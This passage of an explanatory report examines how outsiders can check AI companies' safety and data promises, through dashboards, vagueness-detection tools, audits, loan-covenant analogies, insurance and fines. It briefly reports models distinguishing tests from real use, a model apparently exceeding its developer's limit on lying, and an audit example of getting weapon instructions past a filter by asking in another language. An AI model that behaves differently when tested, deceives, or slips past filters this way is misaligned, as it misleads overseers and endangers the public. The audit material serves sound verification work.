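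The Midas Project's Watchtower does this kind of interpretation for safety policies. It is a public dashboard of changes to AI companies' policies and apparent violations of them, with a longer analysis of each case. Gallagher sorts recent cases by whether a company evaded its rules, ignored them or changed them. Watchtower can also flag a missing document, which software that compares two versions cannot do. For instance, xAI published its full safety framework six months after its own deadline.

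Watchtower's staff depend on what companies and outside testers publish. They could compare Grok Code Fast 1 with xAI's limit on lying only because the model's score was public. A company that had kept the score private might have had no entry, so the number of violations listed for a company is a poor measure of how well it behaves. The entries are also an advocacy group's judgments, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle a disputed one before a model's release.

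### Software that looks for vague wording

Researchers describe a detection tool's errors by its precision, the share of its flags that are right, and its recall, the share of the real cases that it finds. Suppose a set of policies has 1,000 sentences, 100 of which are vague. If a tool flags 150 sentences and 60 of those are vague, its precision is 40% and its recall is 60%.

- Precision = 60 / 150 = 40%
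- Recall = 60 / 100 = 60%
- F1 = 2 × (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 48%

F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. Accuracy can mislead, because a tool that never flagged anything would still classify 900 of the 1,000 sentences correctly. A reviewer who reads every flagged sentence will waste time on false alarms if precision is low, but will miss gaps if recall is low.

Lebanoff and Liu (2018) reported the first large test on privacy policies in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*. They took about 4,500 sentences from 100 policies, choosing only sentences with at least one of 40 suspicious words, such as "may". Five paid workers marked the vague terms in each sentence and rated the whole sentence from 1 (clear) to 5 (extremely vague). At least three of the five agreed on the rating for only 47% of the sentences.

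A program that classified each word without its context found 78% of the vague words, but only 11% of its flags were right. Words such as "may" are not always vague. In "users may post to our website", for example, "may" gives permission. A program that also used the surrounding words found 54% of the vague words, and 68% of its flags were right.

Whole sentences were harder to classify. People rated 1,005 of them vague or extremely vague on average, but the researchers' program put only 73 of those in either class, a recall of 7%. A reviewer who relied on the program would have missed nearly all of the vaguest sentences. It labelled most sentences "somewhat clear", which was the most common rating.

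Climate researchers have tried to measure non-committal promises for whole companies. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, used a language model trained on climate texts to analyse 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large firms. Their cheap talk index is

non-specific climate commitments / all climate commitments

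so a firm with 40 commitments, 10 of them non-specific, scores 25%. Firms that publicly supported a voluntary standard for climate reporting had slightly higher scores, while firms that a group of investors had singled out for pressure had lower ones. Between 2017 and 2020, the total emissions of firms with high scores also grew faster. Bingler and colleagues found no significant link with emissions over the whole period from 2010 to 2020, though, so the index is at best a rough guide to what a firm will do.

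The labels behind the index are also unreliable. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 studies, reports that people who labelled paragraphs as specific or non-specific for this research had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model's F1 on the task was 77%, close to that of much simpler methods. If 6 of the firm's 10 non-specific commitments and 6 of its 30 specific ones were borderline, its score could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on how those were labelled. The review also found that nobody has built a dataset of proven greenwashing, so researchers can't test whether such measures detect deception.

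A similar index for AI companies would have another problem, because a specific promise can still cover very little. For example, "We will test our smallest model on June 1" would improve a company's score even though it covers only one model.

Newer language models are much better at labelling what a policy covers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini reached an F1 of 79% against human labels on ten privacy policies. It did better than four of the nine human labellers and about as well as the others.

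Vagueness is still hard to identify. In *Decoding the Legalese*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to analyse 10,000 privacy policies. Of the practices that applied only to certain data, the model marked 56.5% as under-specified, meaning the policy did not make clear which data it meant. The researchers checked 400 of the model's labels against a person's. The two agreed 97% of the time on whether a statement was negative, as in "we do not share", but only 67% on whether it was under-specified. When they disagreed, a second person, who did not know which label was the model's, preferred the model's in 62% of cases. The model was therefore not the main source of error, since trained people also struggle to agree on what counts as vague.

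Other software looks for promises that the same document contradicts. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) extracted 6,061 statements from the policies of 123 companies, paired promises with descriptions of practice, and filtered the pairs down to 293. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then voted on each pair and confirmed 32 contradictions at 15 companies. In one contradiction, the software company Notion promised not to disclose user information to advertise other companies' products through its services, but elsewhere described disclosing online identifiers through advertising services.

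The 123 policies included those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company was among the 15. This is weak reassurance, partly because their own models supplied two of the three votes. A company can also avoid contradictions by promising very little. And the method compares statements within one policy, so it would miss the conflict between a help article and a contract over when Anthropic deletes a business customer's data.

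Brackin has not checked the results against human experts, so the method's precision is unknown. All three models agreed on only 12 of the 32 contradictions. In an earlier pilot, one human reviewer considered 45 of 71 flagged pairs genuine, but the models dismissed 57, including at least 31 that the reviewer considered genuine.

These tools can help reviewers decide what to read first in a long set of documents, but they still need to read the pages that the tools don't flag. Companies may also learn to write for the software. Bingler and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that firms adjust their wording when they expect machines to read their reports.

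### What the text cannot reveal

Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's clause, however carefully they read it, whether anyone had tested the safeguards. The same is true of most promises about conduct. A safety framework can commit a company to running a filter on every request, but outsiders can't tell from it whether an engineer switched the filter off for a week to fix a fault. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it even harder to tell whether a company has kept its word. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about the 2023 White House pledge, which gave the public almost no way to verify that companies were keeping it.

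The text of a promise also doesn't show how often a company uses an exception. Anthropic, for example, has called its longer storage of flagged chats "rare". If a customer sends a million requests a month, "rare" could mean ten of them or ten thousand. The customer would need the number of flagged chats and the total to know which.

Published test results leave similar doubts about what the company measured. A score may come from an earlier version of the model, from a version with its filters switched on, or from the best of several attempts. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A company could publish an accurate score that is a poor guide to how the model behaves with customers.

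### Checking the procedure and checking the result

An auditor with access to the company can do a procedural or a substantive audit. A procedural audit checks whether the company followed the steps it promised, while a substantive audit checks whether those steps achieved their purpose. The two audits require different kinds of access.

| Promise | Records for a procedural audit | Test for a substantive audit |
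| --- | --- | --- |
| A filter checks every request for help with weapons | Logs of requests and filter results, with totals | Try to get forbidden answers past the filter |
| The company deletes chats within 30 days | Deletion logs and a list of exceptions | Submit marked chats, then search storage and backups for them a month later |
| Only approved staff can read customers' chats | The access log and the list of approved staff | Try to open a chat from an unapproved account |
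| Staff test each new model for hacking skills before release | The dated plan, the model version and the results of every run | Repeat the test on the same version, then try stronger methods |

The auditor also has to choose what to examine. Suppose 2% of chats remain in storage after the deadline. The chance that a random sample of *n* chats includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^*n*

which is 45% for 30 chats and 87% for 100. If the company picks the sample, this calculation no longer applies, because it could leave out the chats that its deletion system missed. An auditor also needs to interview staff without their managers present, see documents without redactions and publish a list of anything the company refused to show. Some limits are reasonable. A company shouldn't hand over model weights or customers' chats for an auditor to take away, but it can let the auditor work with them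 on its own secured computers.

A company can pass a procedural audit and fail a substantive one. Suppose it promises two weeks of outside attacks on a model before release. Its records show that 20 testers worked for 14 days, so it passes the procedural audit. But a substantive auditor finds that all 20 testers wrote to the model in English, and gets instructions for a weapon by asking in another language. Another company might fail the procedural audit because it skipped a promised test, yet have excellent filters.

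Procedural audits are cheaper and easier to repeat, and two competent auditors should usually reach the same answer. They are also the only way to catch a company that skips a step but still gets a good result by luck. Substantive audits require rarer skills and a decision about how good a safeguard must be. According to Gallagher, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is starting to build the means of independent verification.

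Anthropic used to limit its promised outside reviews to procedure. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to commission a review about once a year that would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had completed an assessment on time without judging whether the assessment was any good. This was a defensible start, because hardly anyone had experience auditing such a policy.

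That limit no longer applies to all of Anthropic's outside reviews. The current policy also provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports in some circumstances, including when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. These reviewers can challenge the substance of Anthropic's argument that its risks are acceptable. To check the measurements behind that argument, they would also need access to the models and the test records.

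## How can reviewers put a price on a gap?

A reviewer who finds many gaps in a company's promises needs a way to tell the serious ones from the trivial. Pricing a gap can mean taking points off a rating, as Stelling and colleagues did when they gave less credit for "may" than for "will". It can also mean that a customer pays less or insists on firmer wording, an insurer charges a higher premium, or an investor demands a higher return.

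Ratings are the easiest of these to produce, but they don't measure losses in dollars. Two gaps can each lower a company's rating by one point even if one would cost its customers a hundred times as much as the other. Putting a dollar amount on a gap requires an estimate of the loss. The formula below makes that estimate with ordinary insurance arithmetic, as an illustration rather than an established method for valuing AI companies' commitments.

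### The expected loss

expected annual loss = chance that an excluded case arises × chance that the company then acts on the exclusion × customer's loss

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to process payments, and the agent's developer promises to test "major" updates before release. The bank thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a minor update will contain a serious fault the promised test would catch. It guesses that the developer would skip the test in 30% of such cases, and that the fault would then cost the bank $5 million.

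2% × 30% × $5 million = $30,000

If the bank could trust the developer to keep a firmer promise, removing the word "major" would be worth up to $30,000 a year to the bank. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, then all three together.

| Input changed | Low value | Expected loss | High value | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an excluded case | 1% | $15,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
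| Chance that the developer skips the test | 10% | $10,000 | 90% | $90,000 |
| Bank's loss | $1 million | $6,000 | $20 million | $120,000 |
| All three | As above | $1,000 | As above | $900,000 |

The bank is well placed to estimate its own loss. The developer knows how often it skips tests, so a reviewer who gets that figure from the developer can narrow the range considerably.

A firmer promise is worth less if the developer might break it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer would skip the test anyway, and the contract limits what the bank can recover to $200,000. The bank would still expect to lose 2% × 10% × $4.8 million, or $9,600 a year, so the firmer promise would save it $20,400 instead of $30,000.

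The developer would also give up its freedom to change its terms. If it sees a 10% chance each year that it will want to drop the promise, and doing so would save $150,000, that freedom is worth $15,000 a year. The two sides could then agree on any price between $15,000 and $20,400 a year. If dropping the promise would instead save $1 million, the freedom is worth $100,000 a year, and the developer would refuse the bank's best offer of $20,400.

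That refusal could still be a bad outcome overall, because one test protects every customer. Together, 100 similar banks would gain about $2 million a year from the firmer promise, but each would prefer the others to pay for it.

### What lenders charge for weak promises

Corporate loans offer the best evidence on whether markets price such gaps. A covenant is a borrower's promise to its lenders, for example not to take on more debt. In *The Structure and Pricing of Corporate Debt Covenants*, Bradley and Roberts (2015) describe how a borrower accepts a covenant if the interest saved is worth more to it than the freedom lost. On a $100 million loan, a covenant that lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points saves $100,000 a year.

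Loan covenants have carve-outs too. Ivashina and Vallee (2020), in *Weak Credit Covenants*, analysed 1,240 agreements for loans to heavily indebted companies and found an average of 79 carve-outs in each. The average loan cost 266 basis points (2.66 percentage points) above the benchmark rate. The quarter of loans with the weakest terms cost borrowers over 40 basis points more than the quarter with the strongest. On a $100 million loan, that difference would be more than $400,000 a year.

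Lenders therefore seem to charge something for weak terms, but perhaps not enough. In late 2016, the clothing retailer J. Crew used gaps in its loan agreement to move $250 million of its brand's intellectual property beyond its lenders' reach, then used those assets to back new debt. The agreement was more than 87,000 words long. In *J. Crew, Nine West, and the Complexities of Financial Distress*, Ayotte and Scully (2021) counted twenty-one carve-outs in a section the lenders later regretted.

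J. Crew's loans lost about 10 percentage points of their value. Ivashina and Vallee also found that other companies' loans fell by around half a percentage point if they had many carve-outs, while those companies' shares rose. The carve-outs were already in the contracts, so lenders apparently hadn't fully priced them until they saw a company use one.

Comparing average interest rates on loans with and without covenants can give a misleading price for the covenants. Bradley and Roberts checked 12,425 loans from 1993 to 2001 for six kinds of covenant. Loans with all six had an average interest rate 2.69 percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 0.43 for loans with none. Rates were higher because lenders ask risky borrowers for both more interest and more promises, not because the covenants raised them. When Bradley and Roberts modelled the rate and the terms together, four of the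 six covenants were associated with lower rates and one with higher rates.

Some promises may have no price because nobody would enforce them. In *When Are Financial Covenants Relevant?*, Davydenko, Elkamhi and Salerno (2020) studied a sample that included 739 "covenant-lite" loans, which lack the usual promise to keep the company's finances above a set level. They found no difference in interest rates between these and other loans after accounting for the borrower's debt and collateral. However, they didn't publish that regression, and they warned that it couldn't establish cause.

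Their explanation is easiest to see with invented numbers. A company owes $100 million, has assets worth $90 million and breaks its covenant. If the lenders demand repayment, bankruptcy uses up 20% of the assets and they get $72 million. If they waive the breach, the shareholders keep a stake worth $5 million and the lenders' claim is worth $85 million. The lenders will waive it, so they have no reason to pay for the covenant in the first place. (The J. Crew carve-outs affected a different kind of covenant, one that restricts what a borrower may do, so the two findings are compatible.)

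Lenders can also respond to a gap by changing the contract. In 2020, three companies used a manoeuvre called an uptier, in which a borrower and a bare majority of its lenders push the remaining lenders down the queue for repayment. In *Price Discipline for Non-Price Loan Terms*, Badawi, Buccola and Nini (2023) compared returns on 282 distressed loans, some of which allowed uptiers. Returns on those loans were nearly 100 basis points worse than on the rest, but the result was barely significant and disappeared under other reasonable choices of dates.

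The share of new loans that blocked uptiers rose from 30–40% to almost 90% within two years, even without a clear price signal. Badawi and colleagues suspect that "talk" explains much of the rise. A trade association ran webinars and proposed model wording, and law firms circulated their own versions.

*The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024) found that new loans changed little after J. Crew's manoeuvre, perhaps because the flexibility that allowed it was worth more to borrowers than it cost lenders. Attitudes later hardened, and Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Gets Pushback on J Crew Style Loopholes* (2025) reports that lenders had refused at least three recent attempts to borrow without protections against such manoeuvres.

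A lender that insists on firm promises can lose business. In November 2014, US regulators pressed banks, but not other lenders, to make fewer covenant-lite loans. In *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?*, Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri (2022) found that borrowers who stayed with banks accepted more covenants and got relatively cheap loans in return. About 50 others moved more than $30 billion of borrowing to laxer lenders. The draft is inconsistent about whether banks' interest rates fell overall, so it is better evidence that borrowers switched lenders than of the effect on interest rates.

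Strong promises can look suspicious once weak ones are normal. When 75% of new loans in this market were covenant-lite, one fund manager told Treasury & Risk (2017) that "you do have to think twice" about a loan with a covenant.

### How far the comparison with loans goes

A business customer's data contract resembles a loan in that the customer, like a lender, can read the terms, will bear some of the loss and may be able to negotiate. As with uptiers, the customer may get a different term sooner than a discount. For example, customers who objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule got a new storage arrangement. An association of banks or hospitals could also publish model clauses, as the lenders' association did.

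Gaps in loan covenants are easier to price than gaps in AI companies' commitments for other reasons too. Investors trade loans, so researchers can watch prices move when someone discovers a loophole, but nobody trades contracts for access to Claude or ChatGPT. Lenders also have decades of default records. And a borrower usually needs its lenders' consent to change a covenant, while an AI company can amend many of its promises alone.

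The problem of rights that nobody would use also applies here. If switching providers would cost a customer $1 million and a breach costs it $100,000, the customer will probably stay, so its right to cancel the contract gives it little leverage.

Safety frameworks are less like loans than data contracts are, because a customer usually can't enforce them and much of the harm they are meant to prevent would fall on people other than the customer.

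### Insurance against AI losses

Insurers may have to pay for losses that result from these gaps, and in 2025 and 2026 many responded by declining to cover AI at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and policies for professional mistakes.

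A think tank found that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers were adding explicit cover for AI, while American ones concentrated on exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

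These exclusions raise the same questions of scope as AI companies' promises. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that businesses use AI for many tasks, including screening job applicants. If a policy excludes every claim "arising out of" AI, it might not cover a discrimination claim by a rejected applicant, even if a manager made the final decision.

An exclusion also changes what a developer's promise is worth to the customer, even if the promise's wording stays the same. If insurance would have paid $4 million of the bank's $5 million loss, the gap in the testing promise would cost the bank 2% × 30% × $1 million, or $6,000 a year. Once the insurer excludes AI, that cost returns to $30,000 a year.

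Other companies are trying to make AI insurable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reported that one founder had been an early Anthropic employee and another had been chief operating officer of METR. The standard combines existing frameworks, including one from the US standards agency NIST, with requirements that auditors can check.

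Certification begins with choosing which agents to assess. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest. That is sensible, but customers need to know which agents the certificate covers. Desai warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement.

The certificate can then lead to insurance. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, describes AIUC's cover as "priced on the audit", with annual renewal and new technical tests at least every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs insured its agents this way, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

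AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It therefore has a commercial reason to pass applicants, much as credit-rating agencies had a reason to give good ratings to the companies that paid them. It also has a reason to be strict, because it could lose money on claims involving agents it has certified. That reason is stronger if AIUC bears more of each loss itself instead of transferring it to other insurers.

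AIUC-1 comes closest to examining developers' promises in its supplier requirement, which says a certified company must have a process for checking the providers of its underlying models. The process must cover data handling, personal information, security and compliance (CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*). Someone following it would probably read the provider's data terms and might notice an exception for feedback or flagged chats. But those areas don't clearly include how the provider defines a "frontier" model or when it can amend its safety framework.

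An insurer may read a model provider's terms without factoring them into the premium. The audit that sets the premium mainly examines the customer's own agent, and nothing in these descriptions suggests that a company would pay less if its model provider replaced "may" with "will".

### A capped fine against an earlier release

A gap may also be worth money to the company that uses it. For comparison, suppose a company has no gap to rely on and breaks its promise, skipping a test required by its safety framework and releasing a model 14 days early. The model will bring in $2 billion a year, half of which is left after running costs.

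14/365 × $2 billion × 50% ≈ $38 million

Even if the company were certain to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million, it would earn about 38 times that much from the early release.

The result changes if the penalty is based on revenue. For a company with $20 billion in total revenue, a 6.4% chance of paying the EU's maximum penalty of 3% of that revenue would cancel the expected gain.

This calculation probably overstates the benefit of hurrying, because some customers would buy two weeks later anyway. It also leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and the cost of an accident, any of which could matter more than the fine. But if the framework's wording had excused the company from the test, the company would not face even the $1 million fine.

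### Objections to pricing

Critics can fairly say that the chances in the formula are guesses. The bank's estimates ranged from $1,000 to $900,000, and a precise-looking $30,000 can obscure that range. More data might not help much. Badawi and colleagues calculated that they probably couldn't have detected a plausible price effect even with the contract for every loan in existence in 2020.

A rough estimate can still settle a decision if the customer first calculates the break-even point. Suppose the developer asks $50,000 a year for firmer wording and would reliably keep the firmer promise, and the bank's possible loss is $5 million. The wording is worth buying if the first two chances multiply to more than 1%, which is $50,000 divided by $5 million. The bank doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.1% or 0.3%, since the wording isn't worth buying at either. If its estimates fall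 on both sides of 1%, the formula doesn't settle the decision.

Ratings have a different weakness, since companies may word their promises to score well on the rubric. Suppose a reviewer deducts points for vague words, and a company promises to test "significant" releases. Most readers would count 8 of its 20 releases as significant. If the company replaces the word with a threshold of 10^27 training operations, which none of its models reaches, its clarity score rises but the promise's coverage falls from 40% of releases to zero.

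Loan agreements show how much a definition can weaken a clear numerical limit. Lenders often limit debt to a multiple of the borrower's earnings. Ivashina and Vallee found that the average contract allowed twelve adjustments to the standard definition of earnings. About half of the companies had debt below five times earnings when they borrowed, yet over 70% of contracts let the borrower exceed that level later. Reviewers of AI promises can reduce this problem by scoring what a promise requires in concrete cases and changing some of the cases each year.

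Harm to people outside the contract is the hardest to price. Suppose an exclusion creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a situation that could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the company would act on the exclusion 30% of the time. The expected loss to society is $3 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would count only $150 of that. A customer that expected to bear none of the damage would have no reason to pay for firmer wording.

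Even the $3 million is a poor guide, because it treats a small chance of an irreversible disaster like a modest annual bill. Calculating it also requires somebody to put a dollar value on deaths. Lawmakers can make companies bear more of these costs through liability or larger fines, but a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so for the worst cases lawmakers would have to require the safeguard itself.
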